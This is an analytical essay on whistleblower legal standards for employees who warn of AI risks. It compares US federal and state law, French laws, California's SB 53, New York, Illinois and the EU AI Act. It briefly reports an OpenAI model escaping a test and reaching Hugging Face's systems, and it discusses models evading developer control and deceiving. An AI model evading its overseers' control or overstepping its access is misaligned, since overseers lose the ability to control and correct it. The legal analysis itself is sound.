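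Managers' disagreement about the danger itself is less damaging to a whistleblower's claim. The Employment Law Group, which represented a security specialist named Miller at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes his case in *MSPB Vacates Decision Denying Corrective Action to TSA Whistleblower*. Miller criticized proposed changes to airport explosives screening because he believed they would make it easier to get a bomb onto an aircraft. He alleged that the agency took away some of his leadership duties and proposed to suspend him for 14 days. An administrative judge rejected his claim because he had learned about explosives on the job, without specific education or training, and because managers did not share his view.

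The Board set this ruling aside. It held that the reasonableness of a belief depends on the facts that the employee knew or could easily find out, and that Miller had relevant experience because he had tried to get explosive contaminants past the screening. This helps anyone whose evidence comes from trying to defeat a safeguard, as red-teamers do with AI models. But the Board sent the case back for more proceedings, so the decision, like *Johnston*, shows that an employee may argue about a future danger, not that the employee will win.

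None of the four cases on the court's list is a final victory for someone who warned of a harm that had not yet begun. The law's text and history favor such people, but the decisions that cite them as examples offer rather little support.

### The air marshal

In July 2003 the TSA briefed Robert MacLean and its other air marshals, the armed officers who guard passenger flights, about a plot to hijack airliners. The government had warned that at least one attack could come by the end of the summer. According to the briefing, the hijackers planned to smuggle weapons in camera equipment or children's toys, and to fly into an airport that would not screen them again before they boarded an American flight. A few days later the TSA texted MacLean that it was cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. A supervisor said the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean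 called the inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done. He then told a reporter at MSNBC. After the story ran, members of Congress criticized the cancellations, and within 24 hours the TSA had put marshals back on the flights.

The TSA discovered much later that MacLean was the source, and fired him in 2006 for disclosing sensitive security information without authorization. He argued that he had reported a substantial and specific danger. The government replied that the statute does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and that TSA regulations prohibited his.

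The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. It reasoned that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section, so "law" alone did not include regulations. Otherwise an agency could escape the statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The Court did not decide whether cancelling the missions posed a substantial and specific danger, because the lower court had already sent that question back to the Board.

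The facts still make a good test of the three factors. The harm depended on criminals, as in Chambers's parks, but these criminals were less hypothetical because the government's own briefing had described their method and named a season. The harm was potentially weeks away, and the consequences could have been another September 11. MacLean did not know how likely it was, and presumably nobody else did either. In the Federal Circuit's *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), Judge Wallach wrote separately that the facts alleged, if MacLean proved them, were "at the core" of the Whistleblower Protection Act.

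The government argued in the same court that even the possibility of a marshal on board deters terrorists, and that the disclosure could have had catastrophic consequences. The Federal Circuit recounts this as an argument for dismissing MacLean, but in making it the government also conceded that flights without marshals are more dangerous, at least once someone hostile finds out. The government could answer that the flights were safe as long as nobody knew, and that employees who decide to speak out usually cannot see all the information behind a security decision. The Supreme Court called these concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the president.

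In November 2015 an administrative judge reversed MacLean's dismissal, according to Government Executive's *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins Job Restoration With Back Pay* (2015). MacLean is the clearest example of someone who warned of a disaster that never happened and got his job back under this law. The case is limited as a precedent because an administrative judge's decision does not bind other judges, and because MacLean could rely on a violation of law as well as a danger. He had believed that the cancellations were illegal because a federal statute required marshals on high-risk flights.

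The exception he avoided could still defeat other federal employees' claims. The appeals court cited the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids federal employees to disclose companies' secrets, as an example of a statute that counts as a specific prohibition. A government scientist who tests AI models and gives a newspaper the developer's confidential results could therefore lose whistleblower protection.

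### Private employers

Congress wrote the 1978 standard for civil servants, but later rules extended it to employees of some contractors. In 1992 the Department of Energy set up a program to protect employees of the contractors that run its government-owned facilities. Its rules covered a contractor's employee who in good faith believed that information showed "a substantial and specific danger to employees or public health or safety", as the department explained in a decision about a security company. Congress has since extended similar protection to employees of most federal contractors and grant recipients in section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, which requires a reasonable belief. An AI developer with a federal contract may come under that law. Its wording does not make clear whether the danger must relate to the contract, which matters to an employee worried about a product sold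 to the public.

The effect of the phrase "substantial and specific danger" depends on where a legislature puts it, as New York's law shows. Until 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law protected an employee who disclosed a violation of law that created "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The phrase narrowed the protection because the employee had to show a danger as well as a violation. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the state's highest court narrowed it further by requiring an actual violation, not just a reasonable belief in one. An employee who was right about the danger could therefore lose because of a reasonable mistake about a regulation.

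The amended section, in force since January 2022, protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's activity breaks the law *or* poses a substantial and specific danger. This reversed *Bordell* by making the danger sufficient by itself. The amendment also extended the law to former employees and many independent contractors. A safety tester in New York who believes a lawful product is dangerous now has a claim that a tester in California would have only within the limits of SB 53.

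Illinois adopted the standard for all employers with amendments that took effect in 2025. Its Whistleblower Act covers dangers to employees as well as to the public, and its good-faith test appears, from the wording, easier for employees to meet than New York's reasonable-belief test. The Institute for Law & AI favors similar wording for AI legislation but would add dangers to national security. Several federal AI bills already use the phrase "substantial and specific danger".

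It is hard to say how many states use this standard, partly because the phrase has different roles in different statutes. Florida's law for public employees, like New York's old law, uses it to describe the kind of violation that counts, while Maryland's law for state employees follows the federal model and treats the danger as a separate ground for protection. A count of states where the words appear would include both and miss states that protect reports of danger in other words. Maine protects employees who report a condition or practice that would put anyone's health or safety at risk, and New Jersey protects objections to conduct that conflicts with a clear public policy on health, safety or the environment. For a private-sector employee who wants to warn about a lawful product, the relevant states are those where danger is a separate ground and the law covers private employers. That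 group is small and includes New York and Illinois.

Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act, a railroad may not punish an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". The condition does not have to be substantial, specific or illegal. The statute is much stricter about employees who refuse to work because of a hazard. They must show that a reasonable person would have seen an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no time to remove it without refusing to work.

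The difference makes sense, because a refusal can stop a train, while a report only requires someone to inspect the track. Congress could accept weak evidence for reports because responding to a false one takes few resources. Railroads are also an old industry, so most hazards are familiar and an inspector can usually confirm one within hours. A good-faith rule for reports about AI models would be harder to administer, since checking a single claim might take a team of specialists and access to the model.

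### Whether "specific" shuts out new hazards

People who want a broader rule complain that the word "specific" excludes new hazards, which employees most need to report. The Board has said the law does not protect disclosure of a negligible, remote or ill-defined peril that involves no particular person, place or thing. A new hazard often has no known victims or location, and if the worry is misuse, no known culprit. Chambers won on accidents that had already happened and got no ruling on her vaguer fears. A lawyer would therefore have to tell an employee that a report has the best chance of legal protection after the hazard has hurt someone.

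Defenders of the standard can reply that a hazard can be new without being vague. The items on the Board's list are alternatives, so a particular thing is enough, and a reactor, a set of body armor or an AI model qualifies. Nobody had died in Braga's overboots when he complained, and he lost because of what he knew about their use. Decisions about nuclear workers, who have their own whistleblower statute, support the same conclusion. The Labor Department's *Nuclear & Environmental Whistleblower Digest* reports a 2002 ruling that a safety concern must be specific to a practice, condition, directive or occurrence. A practice can be specific even if nobody has tried it before. However, these workers must also reasonably believe that the practice compromises a safety standard, and a new technology may not have one.

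The Senate committee's example supports the reply. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency who says that the agency should do more has no protection. If the official instead says that a particular factory is putting a particular chemical into a river that supplies a town's drinking water, the disclosure is specific, even if the chemical is so new that no regulation covers it. The official did more work before speaking but did not wait for anyone to fall ill.

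Employees can often show that a danger is substantial and specific. A tester can name the model, describe the test, record how often the safeguards failed and explain what a user could do with the answers. These details also let someone else repeat the test, which makes the report more useful to an agency and easier for a judge to assess.

The probability of harm from a new capability may be impossible to estimate, because the capability has no accident record and even careful study may not reveal the odds of misuse. An unknown probability is not necessarily low, and a judge could accept that a reasonable person would be alarmed without a number. But under the 2008 opinion, judges are to deny protection where the harm could happen only under speculative conditions, and an employer's lawyer would argue that a harm whose probability nobody can estimate is speculative by definition.

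## The case for protecting warnings about uncertain but serious risks

A tester who cannot estimate the odds of harm may still have good evidence that something is wrong. A credible-risk standard would protect a tester who could show that evidence and explain how the problem could cause harm. The closest existing legal models are European, and France has tried three versions since 2013.

### Acting on early evidence

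Much of the reasoning appears in the Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014), a recommendation to the human rights organisation's 47 member states with a commentary. The drafters observed that workers are often the first to know that something is wrong. Before some past disasters, staff raised the alarm early enough to prevent the damage, but nobody listened. The drafters also cited research on 1,000 cases from a British advice line, which found that people speak up more often to prevent further harm than to report damage already done. People who warn of future harm rarely know the full picture, so some will be wrong.

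The recommendation defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a "threat or harm to the public interest" that they learned of through work. Each country decides what the public interest includes, but its law should cover at least breaches of law and human rights, and risks to public health, safety and the environment. The recommendation does not require a risk to be substantial, specific or likely. Under it, a person with reasonable grounds should not lose protection solely because the threat "has not materialised". That would have helped Livingston, the Wyeth trainer, because the judges in his case counted it against him that the plant had met its deadline. However, the recommendation does not bind governments, and an employee cannot sue under it.

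Early evidence is especially thin in AI. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, commented on an early draft of the bill that covered only risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The group pointed out that a problem that ends in catastrophe may at first just "look odd", and asked what would happen to a researcher who had reasonable cause to expect only $500 million of damage.

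Requiring specific evidence silences people when a warning would be most useful. Before a company releases a model, it can still fix or withhold it, but nobody outside has used it and the evidence is incomplete. Once people have misused the model, the evidence is much better, but the company may be unable to withdraw the model, especially if it has published the weights. An employee often cannot get better evidence without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Requiring more proof also gives employees a reason to copy internal documents before speaking, which may expose more secrets than an early question to a regulator would.

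An investigation can be worth its cost even when the disaster it might prevent is unlikely. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, and a $2 million investigation would have an even chance of preventing it, the investigation is worth its cost when the chance of disaster is above 0.4%, or one in 250. The British test for a likely breach or danger requires a chance of more than 50%, which is 125 times as high.

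These numbers are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If checking the report delays a product and costs the company another $48 million, the figure rises from 0.4% to 10%. The calculation also treats each report separately, but a stream of weak reports could exhaust the officials who read them. AIWI responds that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, are in a position to make such reports about advanced AI. That number is a guess, but an AI office would probably receive far fewer reports than a fraud hotline.

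### Three French laws

A French law of 16 April 2013 on health and the environment sets a low threshold for warnings. The final text, in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'indépendance de l'expertise en matière de santé* (2013), gives any person or organisation the right to publish information in good faith if ignorance of it appears to them to pose a serious risk to public health or the environment. An earlier draft published by the Assemblée nationale used "dangerous" instead of "serious risk". The final wording covers uncertain harm more plainly, and "appears to them" makes the judgment of whoever gives the warning the starting point.

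A worker who believes in good faith that the employer's products or processes pose a serious risk must alert the employer immediately, and the employer must explain what it will do. If they disagree about whether the alert is well founded, or the employer does not respond within a month, the worker may go to the state's local representative. The employer may not punish a worker for reporting in good faith to the employer or to the authorities. The law does not expressly extend this protection to workers who use the general right to publish.

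Parliament also gave companies a reason to act on warnings. French product-liability law lets a producer defend itself by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but an employer that fails in its duties after a health or environmental alert loses this defence. The rule would suit untested technology well, because a company could not ignore its own tester and later argue that nobody could have known. The 2013 law also created a national commission to pass alerts to ministers, who must give reasons for their decisions. Unions, members of parliament and approved associations can refer alerts to the commission, but individual workers cannot do so directly.

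In 2016, France adopted a general whistleblower law, Sapin II. Mazetier (2016), in *Amendement n° 1019*, had proposed covering serious risks to the environment, health or public safety. The final law went further, covering crimes, serious breaches of law and any serious "threat or harm" to the general interest, which could include a threat to elections or the financial system. The Sénat's law committee has since read "threat" as covering future events.

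The 2016 law was narrower in other ways. It covered only individuals, who had to act disinterestedly and know the facts personally. They normally had to tell the employer first, then an authority, and could go to the public only if the authority had not dealt with the matter within three months. In December 2021, the committee called the law's record mixed. Someone already in a dispute with an employer risked failing the disinterestedness test. Having to report internally first exposed people to reprisals, and only 51% of private-sector managers had access to an internal reporting system. These problems kept people from using the law, so the 2016 experience is weak evidence about whether a broad definition attracts false alarms.

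A July 2020 ruling by France's highest civil court helps people who warn about uncertain risks. According to Waserman (2021), *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des lanceurs d'alerte*, the court held that an employee acts in bad faith only if they know that the facts they report are false, so failing to prove those facts is not enough. This makes the good-faith requirement fairly easy to meet, but it does not settle how strong the evidence of a threat must be.

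Waserman, a member of the National Assembly, sponsored the bill that became the third law. The Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) dropped the word "serious", so the definition now covers information about "a threat or harm to the general interest". It also let whistleblowers report directly to an outside authority, and replaced the requirement that they be disinterested with a rule against direct payment. Waserman argued that the seriousness test conflicted with the EU directive. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, so France could have kept the test for everything else, as the Sénat's committee wanted.

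Dropping "serious" probably makes little difference to a warning of catastrophe, since a threat to thousands of lives is serious on any ordinary reading, but employers can no longer argue that a very unlikely catastrophe is not a serious threat. The change matters more to someone who reports a modest hazard, who no longer has to show how bad the harm would be.

The 2022 law also limits internal reports to facts that have occurred or are "very likely" to occur in the organisation, though the word "threat" might seem to rule out such a limit. The provision on reports to outside authorities does not repeat this condition. On the wording alone, a tester who fears an unlikely disaster might have a stronger claim after writing to a public authority than after telling a manager. A court could avoid this oddity by treating the alarming test result as a fact that has already occurred.

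### OpenAI and the right to warn

In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares or similar rights he had already earned). According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company backed down after press coverage, and the law offered him little protection. Such an agreement can silence people more effectively than the threat of dismissal, because it still applies after they leave and covers truthful criticism of lawful conduct.

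In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that 11 of them worked or had worked for OpenAI, and that six were anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies, not legislators, to make changes. They wanted companies not to forbid criticism about risk or punish it by taking away vested benefits, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to allow open criticism that protects trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

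All four requests depend on the phrase "risk-related", which the signatories did not define. They described risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction, but did not say how serious or likely a risk must be, or what evidence an employee should have. Such a loose term may be enough for a voluntary promise, since a company that wants open debate does not need to decide which concerns qualify. A court would need a more precise standard to decide whether to order a company to pay damages.

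In response to the complaint that such warnings are speculative, the letter's notes quote the companies themselves. OpenAI had written that artificial general intelligence would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". A company that publishes this cannot easily argue that no reasonable employee would worry about those risks, though it can consistently argue that a particular model does not pose them.

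Legislators have since acted on some of the requests. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and several federal bills would protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken, but Congress has not yet passed any of them. Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from these facts who is right, but the case shows that employees' fear of reprisal did not end when the agreements did.

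The advocates' legal proposals are more cautious than the letter. In a July 2026 guide published by AIWI, Ganz and Koch recommend protecting reports of dangers to public health, safety and national security. They object to SB 53's list of ways a catastrophe might happen and would leave it open to any kind of risk. But they describe "substantial and specific danger" as the better existing standard and do not ask legislators to protect every risk-related concern. They would accept a catastrophic-risk threshold as a fallback.

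They keep a reasonable-belief test, which asks whether a reasonable person "with a similar level of expertise" would believe the same. This is stricter than the standard in AIWI's comments on SB 53, which had asked for a law covering any report made in good faith.

A legal standard that asks what a reasonable tester *would* believe could cause trouble where experts are divided. Suppose four in ten competent testers would find a result alarming. An employer could argue that a reasonable tester would not believe there was a danger, since most did not. The employee would have a much better claim if the law asked whether a reasonable tester *could* believe there was a danger. A legislature that wants to protect warnings about new capabilities should choose "could", because experts are most likely to disagree before anyone has studied the capability properly.

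### Vagueness, company strategy and secrets

The Sénat's law committee objected to the entire phrase "threat or harm to the general interest". It called the phrase extremely vague and said it left judges too much discretion, which makes it hard to know in advance what the law protects. It also objected on democratic grounds that courts and individual whistleblowers would be defining the general interest. In December 2021 the committee replaced the phrase with a reference to the objectives of existing legal rules. The full chamber restored it the next month, according to the Sénat's *La proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des lanceurs d'alerte* (2021).

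A legislature can protect uncertain warnings without using the phrase "general interest", which the committee rightly considered vague. It can name the interests at stake, as the French parliament did in 2013 with health and the environment. The Council of Europe's drafters also wanted each law to define its scope clearly enough for an ordinary person to work out what it covers. The remaining uncertainty would be about whether harm will happen, which is a question of evidence and not of what society should value.

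Employers also worry that an employee who has lost an argument about strategy can present it as a safety warning. The letter's risks include inequality and misinformation, which an employee could connect with almost any product they dislike. Requiring evidence and an explanation of how the harm could occur would exclude many such complaints. A complaint that the company is moving too fast is about strategy, but a report that a particular safeguard failed in testing and cannot be repaired before the release date describes a hazard, even though the remedy would also change the strategy.

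Some employees would still abuse the standard. Ganz and Koch want the law to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. If the threshold were also very low, an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could send a weak warning and gain an advantage in court. The employer could still rebut the claim, but only with clear and convincing evidence. A legislature that lowers the threshold has good reason to be more careful with the presumption.

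Soulier (2013), in *The road to legislative hell is paved with good… ideological… intentions*, made a similar complaint on behalf of industry, warning that the 2013 French law gave radical environmental activists new weapons against whole sectors, such as chemicals, biotechnology and nuclear power. This was a fair description of the law's right to publish, which belonged to anyone, including campaign groups. The complaint is weaker against a law for employees, who risk their careers by speaking and usually know the product better than campaigners do.

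The most serious risk of protecting these warnings is that secrets will leak, because an authority that dismisses a mistaken warning cannot undo a leak. The signatories of the open letter accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The 2022 French law excludes defence, medical and certain legal secrets. It also frees people from civil liability only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing all the information was necessary to protect the interests at stake. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting disclosures to the public in the United States, so their proposal relies on reports to managers and officials.

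With these limits, a company can lose fairly little when an employee is wrong. A tester could tell a regulator that a model's safeguards failed in 30 of 100 attempts without handing over the prompts that defeated them. The regulator would need to know which questions to ask next, so Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives these reports to have its own technical experts or ready access to them. Without that expertise, an official could not recognize a real alarm or quickly dismiss a false one.

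## The thresholds in AI laws and bills

Legislators have begun to write whistleblower rules for AI companies, and most of these rules combine parts of the three standards. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, protects reports that a developer has broken the Act and some reports of dangers where no law has been broken. For those dangers it sets a minimum number of victims, a requirement the Institute for Law & AI calls unprecedented.

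### The danger threshold in SB 53

*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for telling certain people about its activities, or from using a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. The federal civil-service standard uses the same two adjectives in reverse order. A California judge might look to *Chambers* for guidance on the phrase, but is not required to.

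A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm that crosses the 50-person or $1 billion threshold must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

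The Act excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). An employer could therefore answer a tester's warning by showing that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives them.

The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but gives no figure for its probability. Suppose one tester finds a flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people, and a colleague finds a flaw that will almost certainly kill 40. The first flaw has 10 expected deaths and the second has 40. The Act might protect the first tester, if a court accepts that a one-in-a-thousand chance is material. It would not protect the colleague's report as a warning of danger, however good the evidence. SB 53 may therefore come close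 to a credible-risk standard for very large disasters, though this is uncertain because the *Chambers* court linked the word "specific" to the likelihood of harm.

The single-incident rule also excludes some very deadly risks. The Institute gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times. If ten unconnected people used a model's advice to make a nerve agent, and each killed 20 others, 200 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. The Institute adds that the list leaves out cyberattacks and other crimes that a person directs the model to commit, whatever their scale. A court might still treat such a crime as covered if the person typed one instruction and then left the model to work alone, because that is hardly meaningful oversight.

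SB 53's duties to publish information concern frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the definition in its whistleblower chapter refers to any foundation model that a frontier developer builds, stores or uses. A tester at such a company can therefore warn about one of its smaller models.

### Who may report a danger

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. The Institute points out that anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for preventing such theft, so the definition could cover a large share of a company's staff. But a court could limit it to the safety team, or to the part of that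 team that works on catastrophes.

In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as protecting both employees and contractors of large developers. The final Act lowered the early draft's threshold from 100 people to 50 but left out contractors. Leaving them out probably matters more than lowering the threshold. Someone who fears that a model could help start an epidemic cannot know in advance whether it would kill 50 people or 100, whereas a contractor who runs safety tests has no protection under this provision.

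The Institute criticizes the restriction but also gives the best argument for it, which is that employees responsible for critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists has good reason to want better-informed reports. But the reasonable-cause test already screens out many poorly informed ones, since an employee who relies on rumor or misunderstands the evidence will struggle to meet it. The restriction on jobs mainly excludes people who could meet the test. An engineer who trains a model and notices that it behaves strangely may know more than anyone on the safety team. If the engineer is not a covered employee and tells a colleague who is, the danger provision protects the colleague for passing the warning on but does not protect the engineer.

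Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are inadequate as written but that the state could improve them by interpreting the law favorably. An obvious first step would be to read "covered employee" broadly, and the Act requires courts to construe its provisions liberally.

Some supporters of the bill were disappointed with the result. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, California's AI companies could lawfully have fired many of the insiders who have spoken out about them, even under the Act, because those insiders had the wrong job title or raised a problem before it caused harm. The point about job titles is fair, but the point about timing is too strong, because the Act does not require anyone to have been hurt and leaves every employee free to report a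 violation.

The Act is also unclear about who may receive a warning. It names the Attorney General, "a federal authority", the employee's superiors and other covered employees who can deal with the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questions whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and which attorney general the Act means. The Act almost certainly means California's, because it gives that official the power to enforce its penalties and refers to the state's whistleblower hotline. The question about Congress is harder to resolve.

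### Reasonable cause and good faith

Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must provide an anonymous channel for reports made in good faith. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

This channel suits the weak early evidence a tester may have before anyone has studied a capability properly. But an employee without reasonable cause depends on anonymity, which may not last long in a small team. If only one person ran a test, describing the result in a report reveals who wrote it.

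An employee with reasonable cause has much stronger rights. The burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The court may also order temporary relief, and must then consider whether the punishment will discourage other covered employees from speaking. Such an order stays in force during an appeal.

### How a warning can become a report of a violation

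Under section 1102.5, an employee who cannot show a danger to more than 50 people may still be able to report a breach of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and false statements. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. A tester who has found an alarming result can check it against that summary.

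The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, so a false statement about a danger to 40 people falls outside it. It also does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A company could therefore rely on a competent evaluation that reached a different conclusion from the tester's, even if the tester had reasonable cause to report. Companies may also remove information from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns allow. An employee who finds a result missing has to judge whether the company withheld it lawfully.

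A company must publish results only when it releases a model, so before then there may be no false summary to report. It could still break the Act earlier by skipping a review that its framework requires before release, or by misleading the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. If the company follows its procedures and decides to accept the risk, the employee can rely only on the danger provision.

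### The Act's first year

An OpenAI model escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, which shows how high the thresholds are, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the Act but asked California to strengthen it after the escape (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

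The Act's definitions suggest why it did not apply. A loss of control is a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An employee who had foreseen the escape could have pointed to two items on the list of catastrophic risks, a model evading its developer's control and a model carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a material risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. Few people could have supported such a figure before the event, and the outcome would not have made it easier to support afterwards.

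*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI for future policy. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices, while government bodies check their claims. The report urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Employees matter to this plan because most of the information the state receives comes from the companies themselves. In its findings, the legislature described whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency.

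Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often employees have used the Act. California's public-records law does not cover their warnings, and no retaliation lawsuit under the Act appears to have attracted public attention by early December 2026. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the warnings the office has reviewed. The report will include only warnings that covered employees make under SB 53, so it may miss those that other staff make under section 1102.5. If there are only a few warnings, the report may have to be vague to protect the employees' identities.

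The Attorney General can also pass a warning to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This includes warnings about lawful conduct, though no one is obliged to act on them. The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It does not require the same review of the 50-person threshold or the definition of a covered employee.

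### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. California, New York and Illinois have all taken that approach, but they protect employees very differently.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section, though an earlier version did. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. The National Law Review describes the section as covering activities that may pose an "unreasonable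 or substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed the section and replaced "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports the removal, but places it in an earlier amendment to the bill.

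The March amendments also removed a ban on releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, an employee who reported a dangerous release would have been reporting a violation, and a court would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. New York now relies mainly on publication and incident reporting, as California does.

These losses matter less than they would in California, because AI workers in New York can still report a substantial and specific danger under the state's general whistleblower law. That law has no minimum number of victims, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers significant harm to even one person. From 2027, these workers can also report breaches of the RAISE Act. Unlike California, New York does not require an internal reporting channel, which a nervous employee may be more willing to use than a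 law they have never heard of.

Illinois copied California's thresholds. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, with the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, list of causes and reasonable-cause test as in California. The act also requires an anonymous channel that accepts reports made in good faith.

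The Illinois copy leaves out most of California's remedies. Its whistleblower section does not mention attorney's fees, temporary court orders or the employer's burden of proof. Under another section, nothing in the Act creates a private right to sue over violations, and the list of conduct for which the state can fine a company doesn't include retaliation. On its own, the AI-specific protection would therefore be hard to enforce.

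An Illinois employee is better off relying on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which has a good-faith test. A tester who reports a risk that could harm 40 people can use it, and so can an engineer with no safety duties. The new AI law also adds a subsection to that Act, protecting the disclosure "in good faith" of any violation of the AI law. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that this subsection names no recipient and so may cover disclosures to the press. However, the subsection refers to a violation, and a strict court might require that one actually occurred, as New York's highest court did in *Bordell*.

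### The European Union

From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to METR, the European Commission's AI Office that day also gained the power to enforce the rules for the most capable models. The Directive protects only reports of breaches, so a warning of danger must be connected to a legal duty to qualify.

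That connection is easier to make under the AI Act than in California because the Act's duties are broader. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, generally has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, which include weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act sets no minimum number of victims. A company that honestly reports a serious danger and releases the model without adequate safeguards may break no law in California, but in Europe it may be failing in its duty to reduce the risk, and an employee could report the same facts as a breach. A court or regulator would still have to decide how much reduction was enough, as with any general duty of safety.

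The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how companies can comply, gives the employee something more definite to check. Before putting a model on the European market, signatories must send the AI Office a report explaining why its systemic risks are acceptable. An employee who knows that the explanation omits a serious test result has evidence of a broken commitment. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risk, even if that information does not show a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, and must show that it complies in other ways.

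The AI Office accepts reports through an online whistleblower tool, but using it does not itself protect the sender. METR explains that the Directive's enforceable protection applies to employees whose contracts come under EU law. A tester in San Francisco could write to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe and still have no European claim if the company dismissed them. SB 53's danger provision would not clearly help either, since its list of recipients includes federal authorities but not foreign ones.

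### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any business that pays or paid them for work. It would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability", with no computing threshold or minimum number of victims.

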